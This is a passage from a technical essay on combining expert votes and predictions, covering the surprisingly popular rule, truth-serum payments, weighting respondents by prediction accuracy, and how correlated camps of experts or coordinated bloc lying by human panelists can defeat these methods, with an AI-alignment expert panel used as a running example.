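where xₖ is the actual share of votes for k, and pₖᵢ is the share that people who voted for k predicted, on average, for answer i. The sum covers all the answers, including k itself, and the organiser picks the answer with the highest total.

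In the Philadelphia model, "yes" voters predict a share of 1/7 for "no", and "no" voters predict 5/7 for "yes". "Yes" scores 2/3 × (1 + 1/5), or 0.8, and "no" scores 1/3 × (1 + 5), or 2, so "no" wins. The sum in each bracket is one divided by the share a respondent would have expected for that answer before having any evidence of her own. That share was 5/6 for "yes" and 1/6 for "no". The formula therefore divides each answer's actual share by the share expected in advance.

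Prelec and colleagues prove that each group's result is proportional to the probability that the group gave to the correct answer. Voters who answered no gave it a probability of 5/6 and those who answered yes gave it 1/3, which is the same ratio as their results of 2 and 0.8. The organiser can therefore find the best-informed group without knowing the correct answer.

He then has to assume that this group voted for the correct answer. Theorem 3 guarantees this if there is one signal for each answer and if people who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than anyone who votes for another answer does. The 2017 paper gives a table of beliefs that breaks this condition.

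| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who vote for A | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| People who vote for B | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| People who vote for C | 20% | 30% | 50% |

If A is correct, the formula picks B, because the people who voted for B gave A a higher probability (45 percent) than any other voters did, even though they thought B was more likely still. This could easily happen on an expert panel, because strong evidence against one answer makes all the others more likely. A researcher who has ruled out C may be more confident in A than the people who vote for A, and still prefer B.

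The organiser can do better if he also asks for probabilities. Prelec and colleagues give an example with three coins, each equally likely to be the one in play. One favours heads by two to one, one favours tails by two to one, and one is fair. If the fair coin is in play, half the respondents see heads and think the heads coin most likely, and half see tails and think the tails coin most likely, so nobody would vote for the fair coin. But if respondents report what they saw, what they believe and what they expect others to have seen, the organiser can calculate how each coin would divide the tosses, and only the fair coin would produce the even split he observes.

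Coin tosses have names that everyone understands, while the evidence behind an expert's opinion may not fit into agreed categories. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking people only for their own probabilities and, from some of them, what they expect the panel's average probability to be. In the Philadelphia model, yes voters expect the average probability of yes to be 59.5 percent and no voters expect 52.4 percent. Let a be the average if yes is right and b the average if it is wrong. Each group's expectation weights a and b by its own probabilities:

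(2/3)a + (1/3)b = 59.5 and (1/6)a + (5/6)b = 52.4.

Solving the equations gives an a of about 64 and a b of about 50. The panel's actual average is 50 percent, which matches b, so the answer is no. With three possible answers, the organiser needs three people whose beliefs differ enough to give three independent equations. Chen and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct answer in large populations, for any finite number of answers, if most people's evidence is nearly independent given the truth. They say this assumption would be a poor one for voters who all rely on the same few noisy news sources.

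### Careless and dishonest predictions

Few people will calculate a weighted average of two possible worlds, but the rule can still work if they don't. Suppose each respondent predicts the vote in the world she thinks more likely. On Philadelphia, yes voters then predict 95 percent and no voters predict 67, for an average of 86 percent. This is even further above the actual share, so the rule still picks no. Prelec and colleagues show that this holds generally, because people who are right about the answer predict the votes correctly and everyone else underestimates the vote for the correct answer.

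Other respondents may find the task too hard and predict 50 percent. If everyone did, the surprisingly popular answer would be the majority's answer. Prelec and colleagues say that such predictions move the result toward majority opinion without removing the benefit of the informative ones. That is true of the average prediction, but the final answer can still change. In the Philadelphia model, the rule picks the wrong answer once about 46 percent of the panel, spread evenly over both sides, predict an even split. On the Columbia question, where the majority is right, such predictions do no harm.

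Predictions near 50 percent were common in the paper's surveys. In the surveys about state capitals, 36 percent of predictions were between 40 and 60 percent, and in one about general knowledge, 56 percent were. Some of these predictions were presumably careful estimates.

The rule also depends on dissenters knowing that they dissent. If the yes voters on the Philadelphia question predict 86 percent yes votes, as before, the rule works as long as the no voters predict at least 29 percent. It fails if the people who know that Harrisburg is the capital assume that almost everyone else knows it too.

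The rule pays nobody, so a respondent who cares about the result has no reason to predict honestly. Suppose 21 people answer the Philadelphia question and split 14 to 7 for yes. If four of the yes voters predict that nobody will vote yes, the average prediction falls from 81 to 65 percent, which is below the actual yes vote of 67 percent, so yes wins. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with truth-serum payments.

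Schoenebeck and Tao use the median prediction instead of the average. In the same panel, four false predictions would lower the median only to 71 percent, so "no" would still win. Changing the result would take eleven false predictions. Their questionnaire also lets a member of the hiring department say that he wants the candidate whatever anyone else thinks. The organiser records a favourable vote and a prediction of zero on his behalf. Lying could not have helped the candidate more, so he has no reason to pretend to be undecided. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that, in a large enough group, no coalition can gain more than a negligible amount by answering dishonestly. The proof assumes that everyone knows how many members are committed to each side.

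### The best answer in light of the available evidence

Prelec and colleagues claim that the rule "always selects the best answer in light of available evidence". Within the model, the best answer is the correct one, because a very large number of independent signals leaves no doubt about which world is actual. Outside the model, as they acknowledge, the best answer may be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading.

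The rule corrects for misleading evidence that everyone has, but it can fail when only a minority has it. Everyone knows that Philadelphia is a large city, so everyone expects this to influence the votes. But suppose a third of the people asked about Columbia had read a false report that South Carolina had moved its capital to Charleston. They would vote no and expect most people, who had not seen the report, to vote yes. The organiser could receive the same votes and predictions as in the Philadelphia case, and the rule would then give the wrong answer, that Columbia is not the capital.

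The rule gives extra weight to information that only some people have, whether or not that information is true. If a minority of the alignment panel had read about an unpublished experiment with a serious flaw, their mistaken conclusion could be surprisingly popular for the same reason a correct one would be.

Prelec and colleagues recommend making this limit explicit in the question. The organiser can ask whether current evidence makes it more likely than not that global temperature will rise by more than a certain amount, instead of asking whether it will. The alignment panel could likewise say whether current evidence favours the view that a method would work on far more capable systems.

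## How often the surprisingly popular answer is right

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 yes-or-no items whose answers they knew, and it made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The gain was much larger for some kinds of question than for others. Other researchers tested the rule on sports results and elections and found small gains or none.

### Capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art

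| Question | Items | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city the state's capital? | 50, put to three groups | 51 business students, 32 Princeton students, 33 people from MIT |
| Is this general-knowledge statement true? | 80 | 39 online workers |
| Is this skin lesion malignant? | 80 | 25 dermatologists |
| Is this artwork worth more than $30,000? | 90, put to two groups | 20 MIT graduate students, 20 art professionals |

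The surprisingly popular rule made 48 percent fewer errors than a majority vote on questions about capitals, but only 14 percent fewer on general knowledge. It also had the highest Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with the correct answers beyond chance, in all seven studies.

In some of the studies, respondents also reported how confident they were. On those items, the rule made 35.8 percent fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2 percent fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It made 22.2 percent fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant. The 2017 paper reports 290 such items, although the three studies it lists as measuring confidence contain only 210.

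### How many votes an answer needs

The art studies show most clearly what the rule does. Both groups knew that most art is cheap, so people who did not recognise a work tended to value it below $30,000. That is a sensible guess for one person, but a vote counts the same background fact once for every voter. The average professional had a 30 percent chance of correctly calling a $100,000 work expensive, while the majority of professionals got such a work right only 10 percent of the time. The surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50 percent to about 25 percent.

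That figure follows from the respondents' predictions. Professionals who called a work expensive expected 53 percent of their colleagues to do the same, and those who called it cheap expected 14 percent to call it expensive. If a share x of the panel votes "expensive", the average prediction is 0.53x + 0.14(1 − x). The actual share exceeds the average prediction when x is above 23 percent. The same calculation for the other studies gives the last column below. It uses averages over all of a study's questions, so the threshold for any one question could be quite different.

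| Answer | Share predicted by those who gave it | Share predicted by those who did not | Share of votes it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city is the capital | 73% | 49% | 64% |
| The statement is true | 59% | 45% | 52% |
| The lesion is malignant | 79% | 34% | 62% |
| The work is expensive (students) | 46% | 22% | 29% |
| The work is expensive (professionals) | 53% | 14% | 23% |

On the general knowledge items, the threshold was almost the same as for a majority vote, so the rule could rarely improve on it. The average prediction was between 40 and 60 percent on 81 percent of these items, compared with 22 percent of items in the other studies.

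Another limitation is that the rule is meant to pick the answer more likely to be correct, regardless of how harmful each kind of error would be. For skin lesions, it would typically require more than a simple majority to call a lesion malignant, even though a doctor would usually rather biopsy a harmless mole than miss a cancer.

### Questions that mislead the majority

Each state capitals question named the state's most populous city, which is the capital in only about a third of states, so anyone who reasoned from a city's size would usually be wrong. For general knowledge, Prelec and colleagues ran a pilot and then picked 80 questions so that the pilot majority had been right on 39, wrong on 39 and tied on two.

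This is a reasonable way to test whether the rule can correct a mistaken majority. But it makes the overall gain a poor guide to other questions, because the rule can help only when the majority is wrong and otherwise can only do harm. Suppose it overturns half of all wrong majorities and a tenth of all right ones. If the majority is wrong on 50 questions out of 100, the rule reduces errors from 50 to 30. If the majority is wrong on only 10, the rule increases errors from 10 to 14.

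Small tests can also miss a real advantage. Prelec and colleagues simulated questions that fit their model perfectly, with individuals right 75 percent of the time and majorities right 86 percent of the time. With 50 questions and 30 respondents, the rule was significantly better than majority voting in only 392 of 1,000 simulated studies.

### Football, elections and basketball

Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, applied the rule to events that had not happened yet. Each week of the 2017 American football season, they asked 100 online workers to predict the winner of every game and the share of others who would agree. Their main analysis used only the people who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", about 18 a week. They chose this group after looking at the data, and the rule did much worse when they included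 everyone.

Lee and colleagues first reported that the surprisingly popular rule had picked the winner in 174 of 256 NFL games, just ahead of the majority vote's 172.5 (a tied vote counts as half). After another researcher alerted them to errors, their *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* reduced the figure to 170, slightly below the majority. The rule still beat 69 of 94 media pundits, but a simple vote would have done so too. The rule was right and the majority was not in 41 games, and the reverse was true in 39. When the rule overruled the majority, it was therefore right only about half the time.

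In one of these games, a difference of two percentage points was enough to overrule a large majority. Only 22 percent of the group expected the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but the average prediction was that 20 percent of the group would expect this. The rule therefore picked the Browns, and they lost.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three more tests and registered their plans in advance. They measured people's knowledge of the subject with both quizzes and self-ratings. The table gives the share of outcomes each method predicted correctly. The last column is for FiveThirtyEight, a website that makes statistical forecasts.

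| Events and forecasters | Majority | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| The same games, best quiz scores | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US election races, all online workers | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| The same races, self-declared experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
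| The same races, best quiz scores | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The surprisingly popular rule did best of the three voting methods whenever the forecasters had shown that they knew the subject. Rutchick and colleagues think this is because experts are also better at judging what other people know. But the margins are small. Across the two groups with the best quiz scores and the group of basketball fans, the rule was right 534 times out of 791 and the majority 521.5 times. The rule therefore made about 5 percent fewer errors than the majority, compared with 21 percent fewer in the 2017 studies. The basketball test also departed from its registered plan, and Rutchick and colleagues call it somewhat exploratory.

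On the elections, the surprisingly popular rule did worse with self-declared experts than with the whole sample, and worse than a majority vote among those same experts. An organiser who wants a panel of experts may need to test for expertise rather than rely on people's own claims, and that requires at least some questions with known answers.

### Rankings

The answer to some questions is a ranking. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, and few people could predict what share of a group would choose each ranking. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, asked for less detailed predictions. Their 720 online participants compared sets of four countries by population, films by box-office earnings or paintings by auction price. In one version, each person ranked the four options and then gave the ranking they expected to be most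 common. In simpler versions, people named only their top choice, or only the option they thought would be the most popular.

The researchers then applied the rule to each pair of options separately. A prediction that most people will put Russia above Vietnam does not include a percentage, so they converted such predictions into percentages using two numbers fitted on 15 questions, and tested the method on the other 45. It recovered the true order better than conventional voting rules that ignored predictions, even when the votes and the predictions were each no better than guesswork on their own. Hosseini and colleagues also suggest that an organiser who can ask for more detail in either the votes or the predictions, but not both, may do better to choose the predictions.

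These results are encouraging, but fitting the two numbers required knowing the correct answers. An organiser whose question can't be checked would have to use numbers fitted on other kinds of questions.

### Weighting people by their predictions

The surprisingly popular rule averages people's predictions of the vote, so it ignores how accurate each prediction was. An organiser can measure that accuracy without an answer key by comparing each prediction with the actual vote. *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people who predict others' answers well are also more likely to be right themselves.

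A simple way to use this works as follows.

1. Each respondent votes and predicts the vote shares.
2. The organiser measures how far each prediction missed the actual shares.
3. He weights each respondent's vote by one divided by the size of her miss.
4. He picks the answer with the largest weighted vote.

In the earlier model of the Philadelphia question, 67 percent of the panel vote "yes". The "yes" voters predict that 86 percent will vote "yes", which is off by 19 points, and the "no" voters predict 71 percent, which is off by about 5. Each "no" voter therefore gets four times the weight of a "yes" voter, and "no" wins by two to one with only a third of the votes. On the Columbia question, where the majority was right, the "yes" voters made the better predictions and "yes" wins by five to one.

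This works because the size of an ideal respondent's miss is proportional to the probability she gave to the wrong answer.

Weighting votes by how accurately people predict the vote may still give a correct minority too little weight to win. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) gives an example in which two answers, A and B, start out equally likely. If A is right, 80 percent of people see evidence for A; if B is right, 70 percent still do. When B is right, the 70 percent who vote for A predict that A will get 75 percent of the vote, and the people who vote for B predict 74 percent. These predictions are off by about 5 and 4 points, so each B voter gets only a third more weight than each A voter, and A wins. The surprisingly popular rule correctly picks B, because A's 70 percent is less than either group predicted. With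 real respondents, careless errors could easily hide the one-point difference between the groups' predictions.

People can also predict votes well without knowing the right answer, for example because they follow opinion polls and know what the public believes. A specialist who assumes that everyone has read the same papers may answer the question correctly but predict the vote badly.

Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd when past performance is unknown*, use a different sign of expertise. They ask each person for her own probability and the average she expects others to give, and weight her forecast by the gap between the two. They reason that a person with strong private evidence will have moved far from the probability suggested by what everyone knew at the start, and will expect others to have moved less.

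In the Philadelphia model, people who vote yes give yes a probability of 67 percent and expect the average forecast to be about 60 percent. People who vote no give yes 17 percent and expect an average of about 52 percent. The gap is five times as large for no voters, so each of their forecasts gets five times the weight. The weighted average is 31 percent, compared with 50 percent for a simple average. Averages of forecasts tend to be too close to 50 percent, so Martinie and colleagues then apply a formula that moves the result from 31 percent to about 12 percent.

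Martinie and colleagues tested their method on 500 true-or-false statements from American school science, with 459 online participants who each answered 100. On a scale where 100 is a perfect forecast, the method scored 6.2 points more than a simple average that they had made more extreme in the same way. It had a large advantage over this average on the hardest statements, but no significant advantage on the easiest, where nearly everyone knew the answer. On an existing set of college basketball forecasts, it did no better than the alternatives. Martinie and colleagues suggest that this crowd may not have contained any experts. In *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022) also aim to use predictions to identify experts as well as to correct a crowd's bias.

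### A model of how the panel answered

The surprisingly popular rule treats a two-point gap between an answer's actual and predicted vote shares the same as a thirty-point gap. McCoy and Prelec replace the rule with a statistical model of how a panel might have produced its votes and predictions, and use it to infer the probability of each answer from the data.

1. Everyone starts with the same prior probability for each answer. The organiser does not know it, so the model treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.
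2. Each respondent receives one of two signals. The model does not know how common they are either. It assumes only that the signal for yes is more common if yes is right than if no is right, so most people may still receive the wrong signal.
3. Each respondent votes and predicts in the light of her signal, but her prediction contains some error.
4. The computer considers the possible priors, signal frequencies and correct answers, and gives more weight to combinations that would have been likely to produce the actual data. The total weight for each answer gives its probability.

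In the earlier Philadelphia example, both groups predict a larger yes vote than the actual 67 percent. The statistical model can explain this without assuming any error only if no is right, so it favours no. For the Browns and the Steelers, a small amount of error could explain the two-point gap, so a model of this kind would presumably have favoured the Browns much less strongly than the simple rule did.

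The third step assumes that people's predictions reflect their own evidence, which psychologists have often found. In one study that McCoy and Prelec describe, about half of the students said they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who agreed expected 61 percent of others to agree, while those who refused expected 30 percent to agree. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, but it is reasonable for a person to treat her own choice as a sample of one.

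When the same people answer several questions, the model can also estimate each person's expertise. Many other models do this by assuming that people who agree are knowledgeable, which fails if most of them share a mistake. McCoy and Prelec report that their model performed well against several competitors on data from seven studies, which included art prices and skin lesions. These appear to be the 2017 studies, so the comparison is little evidence of how the model would do on new kinds of question. Like the rule, the model assumes a common prior and independent signals.

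### Worst cases

Theorists have instead asked how badly a method can do when the organiser does not know how the experts got their information. Suppose two experts with independent evidence both say that an event is 70 percent likely. If they both started from a prior of 50 percent, their combined evidence makes the event 84 percent likely. If they started from 70 percent, neither has learned anything, and the right answer is still 70 percent. If they started from 90 percent, both have found evidence against the event, and the right answer is 38 percent.

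*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) reviews results on this two-expert case. The usual measure is regret, the extra squared error compared with someone who knows the prior and how the evidence arose. No formula can guarantee a regret below about 0.0225. A 2025 algorithm guarantees 0.0226, and a simple method that uses the average of the two forecasts as the prior guarantees 0.0260. For comparison, a forecast of 50 percent always has a squared error of 0.25. So when two experts have independent evidence, their forecasts can be combined without knowing the prior and with little added error.

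Forecasts from larger panels with overlapping evidence are much harder to combine. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, cite earlier results showing that, in the worst case, combining any number of forecasts is only a constant factor better than picking one expert at random. They then show how much it can help to ask an expert about the others. Suppose three experts are estimating the sum of four independent numbers, each of which is zero on average. All three see the first number, which is 5, and each also sees one of the others, which are 2, −1 and 3. The organiser cannot tell from their reports of 7, 4 and 8 how much of the evidence is shared. But if he asks the first expert to predict the second's report, she will say 5, because she expects the number she hasn't seen to be zero. He can then subtract 5 from each report to get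 the private numbers, and add them to the shared 5 to get the total, 9.

In the general version of this model, any group of experts may share a piece of evidence. Frongillo and colleagues prove that one suitable question per expert is enough to recover the best possible estimate. With fewer questions, the worst-case error falls linearly with the number of questions, so asking a panel of twenty five questions in total would achieve only 25 percent of the possible improvement. Some questions are also hard to answer, since an expert may have to say what she thinks a second expert expects of a third.

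These guarantees assume that every expert knows exactly how evidence is distributed among the others. The payments that keep the experts honest also depend on the true value, directly or through a chain of other answers, so the organiser must eventually learn it. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, study an organiser who already knows how each expert's forecasts vary across types of case, as a hospital might from years of records. Such an organiser can often build a better forecaster from the existing ones, but the organiser of a panel on a new question has no such records.

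### From questions with answers to questions without

The experimenters in all of these tests could look up the right answer in an atlas, an auction record, a biopsy report or a list of results. Any test of accuracy needs a known right answer. Anyone who uses the surprisingly popular rule on a question nobody can check therefore has to infer that the question resembles the ones on which the rule worked.

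There is some reason to doubt that the rule would work as well on questions that never resolve. On the questions about capitals, a few respondents knew the answer and knew that others did not. Nobody knows who will win next week's football game, and the rule's advantage on forecasts was small even among people who had proved their knowledge. The capitals questions were also chosen to mislead, however, so the difference in results may not be due only to what respondents knew. The dermatologists are an intermediate case. They had not seen the biopsy results, but they had ten years of experience on average and had presumably learned from earlier patients which features are misleading. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on a question that never resolves.

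In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec says the method's success depends on a hierarchy of knowledge in which "the expert knows what the non-expert will think". He says such a hierarchy often exists, though minorities can be badly wrong. An organiser can look for some signs of it without an answer key. The two sides should make different predictions, few predictions should sit near 50 percent, and the dissenters should expect to be outvoted. The general-knowledge study failed the second check, as anyone could have seen before marking the answers. Passing the checks would not be enough, because a minority misled by the same false report could also pass them.

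Trying the rule on the same panel, with questions from the same field that have been settled or soon will be, would give better evidence. The organiser should choose the questions without regard to whether the majority was right, and should record the votes and predictions before anyone on the panel knows the answers. Only questions on which the rule and the majority disagree would help to choose between them. With 20 such questions, the rule would have to be right on at least 15 for the result to be statistically significant. In the football study the two methods differed on about three games in ten, so an organiser might need 65 or more settled questions to get 20 disagreements.

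The settled questions would also have to draw on the same knowledge as the unsettled one. If the rule works for dermatologists judging photographs of lesions, that is a good reason to use it on a lesion nobody will biopsy, but a much weaker reason to use it when the same dermatologists disagree about whether screening healthy people does more good than harm. Even for lesions nobody will biopsy, the evidence is imperfect, since every lesion in the 2017 study had been biopsied, presumably because a doctor had already found it suspicious.

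## What happens when experts form camps

The proofs for the truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule assume that experts' evidence is independent once the truth is fixed. Experts who trained together, read the same papers or start from the same assumptions violate this condition. They form camps, which are groups whose members' judgments are correlated because of what they share. Members of a camp may all make the same mistake or agree on what to report, and members of different camps may give the same answer for opposite reasons.

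### The same answer for different reasons

Prelec's 2004 paper gives the example of a survey about an art exhibition, in which a quarter of the respondents are experts and the rest are laymen. The exhibition has a 25 percent chance of being original and is otherwise derivative. Experts tend to like original work, while laymen slightly prefer derivative work.

| | Chance of liking an original show | Chance of liking a derivative show |
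|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70% | 10% |
| Laymen | 10% | 20% |

Everyone knows these figures. Overall, 25 percent of the sample will like the show if it is original and 17.5 percent if it is derivative. A layman who likes it has evidence that it is derivative, and therefore that fewer people will like it than the group predicts. She expects her own opinion to be surprisingly rare, but the truth serum requires her to expect it to be surprisingly common.

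The table gives the information scores she can expect, in thousandths of a point, using base-2 logarithms. The short survey asks only whether people liked the show. The long survey also asks whether they are experts, and each combination of the two responses is scored as a separate answer.

| Survey | What she reports | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Liked it | −66 |
| Short | Did not like it | +12 |
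| Long | Layman, liked it | +45 |
| Long | Expert, did not like it | +33 |
| Long | Layman, did not like it | −18 |
| Long | Expert, liked it | −826 |

She does best by lying in the short survey and telling the truth in the long one, though in the long one the truth is only slightly better for her than posing as an unimpressed expert. The longer survey fixes the problem because the organiser knew which distinction between experts mattered. On an alignment panel, the relevant distinction might be between theorists and experimenters, and the organiser may not think to ask about it.

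Experts who vote the same way for different reasons are less of a problem for the surprisingly popular rule. Its proof for two answers allows any number of signals behind the same vote, provided that the experts' signals are independent of each other given the true answer.

### Many votes, two pieces of evidence

Now suppose the experts are not independent but split into two camps, one with 60 percent of the panel and the other with 40 percent. Each camp relies on one shared piece of evidence. Each camp's evidence points to the right answer 80 percent of the time, independently of the other's. Before seeing the evidence, everyone gives "yes" a 30 percent chance, and everyone knows how the camps work.

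A member whose evidence favours yes raises her estimate to 63 percent and votes yes, while one whose evidence favours no lowers hers to 10 percent and votes no. Each knows that her own camp will vote as she does, so she only has to predict how the other camp will vote. Yes voters put the chance that the other camp will vote yes at 58 percent, and no voters put it at 26 percent.

| Larger camp | Smaller camp | How often | Actual yes vote | Average prediction | Rule picks | Chance that yes is right |
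|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 22% | 100% | 80% | Yes | 87% |
| Yes | No | 16% | 60% | 56% | Yes | 30% |
| No | Yes | 16% | 40% | 36% | Yes | 30% |
| No | No | 46% | 0% | 12% | No | 3% |

When the camps split, their evidence cancels out and the probability of yes returns to 30 percent, but the rule still picks yes. Over all four cases, the rule is right 73.6 percent of the time. An organiser who followed the larger camp would be right 80 percent of the time. The best use of the evidence is to choose no whenever the camps split, which would raise the organiser's overall accuracy to 86.4 percent.

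The rule fails here because it corrects for the prior. Everyone expected few yes votes, so a moderate number looks surprisingly high. In a large panel with independent evidence, the organiser could infer the right answer from that surprise. With two camps, the panel splits about a third of the time, and the organiser learns nothing about the answer from a split.

The sizes of the camps don't affect the verdict either. In a split, the actual yes vote exceeds the average prediction by the product of the two camps' shares times 0.16. This gap is 3.9 percentage points for camps of 60 and 40 percent. For camps of 99 and 1 percent it is less than 0.2 points but still positive, so a camp with 1 percent of the votes would win if it said yes. If the prior were even, the gap would be zero and every split would end in a tie, however many experts the organiser polled.

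These results assume the members know they share evidence. If they mistakenly thought everyone's evidence was independent, the larger camp would win a split under the even prior. Under the 30 percent prior, yes would still win both kinds of split.

Recruiting more experts does not help when the new members have the same evidence as the old ones. *Tell Me Why* (2025) analyses a less extreme case, in which the strength of each expert's evidence follows a bell curve and, once the truth is fixed, the correlation between any two experts' evidence is the same, ρ. Adding up everyone's evidence gives the right answer only when ρ is zero. Otherwise, the formula implies that the organiser should divide the total from n experts by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With twenty experts and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so the panel is worth slightly less than two independent experts. At that correlation, even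 an unlimited number of experts would be worth only two independent ones. The organiser has to know ρ to make this correction, and cannot learn it from one set of answers to one question.

### Why a better formula is not enough

The organiser can't count on finding a formula that handles camps better using the same votes and predictions, because two situations that call for opposite answers can produce the same questionnaires. Suppose that in the 60–40 example yes and no instead start out equally likely, and that each camp concludes yes 65.5 percent of the time if yes is right and 10.5 percent of the time if it is wrong. The members would vote and make predictions just as before. But a split would now make yes 71 percent likely, because a camp is more likely to conclude no when yes is right than to conclude yes when it is wrong.

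*Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (Pan, Chen and Kong, 2023) studies two experts who each recommend yes or no and predict the other's recommendation. Each expert can stand for a camp that shares one signal. The paper measures a decision rule by its regret, which is how much less likely the rule is to be right than someone who knows how the evidence arose. If nothing limits how the experts' signals are correlated, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.5, even if it uses the predictions. An organiser can guarantee a regret of no more than 0.5 by always following the first expert.

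The predictions help somewhat if the two signals are independent once the truth is fixed. When the experts may differ in quality, Pan and colleagues recommend following whichever expert predicted the other's recommendation more accurately. For rules that always give a definite answer, this lowers the guaranteed limit on regret from 1/2 to 1/3. However, tossing a coin when the experts disagree limits regret to 1/4 without any predictions, and no rule that uses predictions can do better. For two equally good experts who always vote with their signals, predictions lower the best known limit from 0.1716 to 0.1673.

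These are worst-case figures, and a rule may do better in practice. In the 60–40 example, though, following the better predictor has the same fault as the surprisingly popular rule. When the camps split, the yes camp gave the other camp's actual vote a 42 percent chance, and the no camp gave it 26 percent. So the organiser would follow the yes camp and be wrong 70 percent of the time.

The organiser can at least look for signs of camps. In the model with independent evidence, yes voters' and no voters' predictions both fall on the same side of the actual vote. In the split where the smaller camp says yes, the no voters predict a 10 percent yes vote and the yes voters predict 75 percent, with the actual 40 percent between them. This pattern should make the organiser suspicious, but it does not prove there are camps, because people who merely overestimate how many others agree with them also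 produce it. In the 2017 study, the art professionals' predictions were far enough apart to justify this suspicion for many works, and the rule still did well with them.

### Different starting points

Camps may also disagree before they see any evidence. Suppose 45 percent of a panel are optimists, who initially give an alignment method an 80 percent chance of working, and 55 percent are pessimists, who initially give it a 20 percent chance. Each member then receives independent evidence.

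If the evidence is right nine times out of ten, members vote with their evidence whatever their starting point. An optimist with discouraging evidence falls to 31 percent confidence that the method works and votes no, while a pessimist with encouraging evidence rises to 69 percent and votes yes. About 90 percent of the panel therefore vote for the right answer. People who know this will predict that its share of the vote is somewhere between 10 and 90 percent, so the right answer is surprisingly popular. The members have to agree on how the votes would divide if the method worked and if it didn't, but not on which is more likely.

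The result changes if the evidence is right only 70 percent of the time. An optimist with discouraging evidence still gives the method a 63 percent chance of working and votes yes, while a pessimist with encouraging evidence gives it 37 percent and votes no. The vote is 45 to 55 whether or not the method works. The combined evidence of thousands of members would settle the question, but the votes would not reflect any of it.

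If everyone knew the sizes of the camps, they would all predict a 45 percent yes vote and the rule would return a tie. If they don't, their mistakes about the sizes decide the verdict. Suppose the optimists believe that 60 percent of the panel will vote yes. If the pessimists expect 40 percent, the average prediction is 49 percent, which is above the actual 45 percent, so no wins. If the pessimists expect 30 percent, the average is 43.5 percent and yes wins, even though nothing about the method has changed.

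In a dispute of this kind, a prominent camp is at a disadvantage. People who often hear from it tend to overestimate its numbers, so its answer tends to get fewer votes than predicted. An obscure camp benefits because people tend to underestimate its numbers, even if it is obscure because its arguments are bad.

Payment rules that use many similar questions can allow for differing priors, as in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018). A panel with only one question can't use that approach, but it could ask its members how much the evidence changed their views, as Schoenebeck and Tao do with their hiring department.

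### Predicting as a bloc

So far everyone has been honest, but the members of a camp may care more about the verdict than about their payments, and they can talk to one another. Suppose a camp with 40 percent of the votes supports yes and honestly predicts a yes vote of 55 percent, because it hopes for some outside support. The rest of the panel all vote no and predict a yes vote of 35 percent. The average prediction is 43 percent, which is above the actual yes vote of 40 percent, so no wins. If the yes voters agree to predict 1 percent instead, the average falls to 21 percent, which is below the actual yes vote, so yes wins.

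The truth-serum payments that Prelec and colleagues suggest as a safeguard deter someone who acts alone. With the weight α set to 1, a yes voter who predicts 1 percent for yes scores about 1.1 points less than if she had been honest, and her prediction barely changes the average. But if the whole camp does the same, the geometric mean of the predictions for yes falls from 42 percent to 8 percent. Yes is then much more common than predicted, so each member of the camp gains 1.6 points on her information score.

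| | Yes voters predict 55% | Yes voters predict 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction for yes | 43% | 21% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Average payment to yes voters | −0.09 | +0.38 |
| Average payment to no voters | +0.06 | −0.25 |

The payments sum to zero, so the honest voters pay for the dishonest ones' success.

The table uses the actual vote, which the camp would not know in advance. If its members really expected a yes vote of 55 percent, predicting 1 percent would lower their expected payment. Their most profitable joint prediction would be 25 percent, which would raise each member's expected payment by about 0.11 points. This would still change the verdict, because the average prediction would be 31 percent. Giving predictions three times as much weight would raise the camp's most profitable lie to 48 percent, and "no" would win again, but only if the camp cared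 about the money.

The other camp can retaliate by predicting that nearly everyone will vote yes. If both sides lie as much as possible, yes voters predict that 0 percent will vote yes and no voters predict 100 percent, so the average prediction for yes equals the share of no voters. Yes then gets a larger share than predicted only if it has more votes than no, so the surprisingly popular rule gives the same result as a majority vote.

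Using the median prediction limits how far a minority can shift the result, but on a panel with two camps the median is the larger camp's prediction. Here it would be 35 percent, so "yes" would win even if everyone were honest. The larger camp could also set the median wherever it liked.

An organiser with many questions can make coordination harder by shuffling their order and hiding which ones two people share, as in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). Neither is possible when the organiser asks everyone the same single question.

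### Asking people which camp they belong to

If the organiser knew the camps, he could treat each as a single witness. In the 60–40 example, he would need to know each member's camp, her probability for yes, and how likely she thinks the other camp is to vote yes. When the camps split, he could then proceed as follows.

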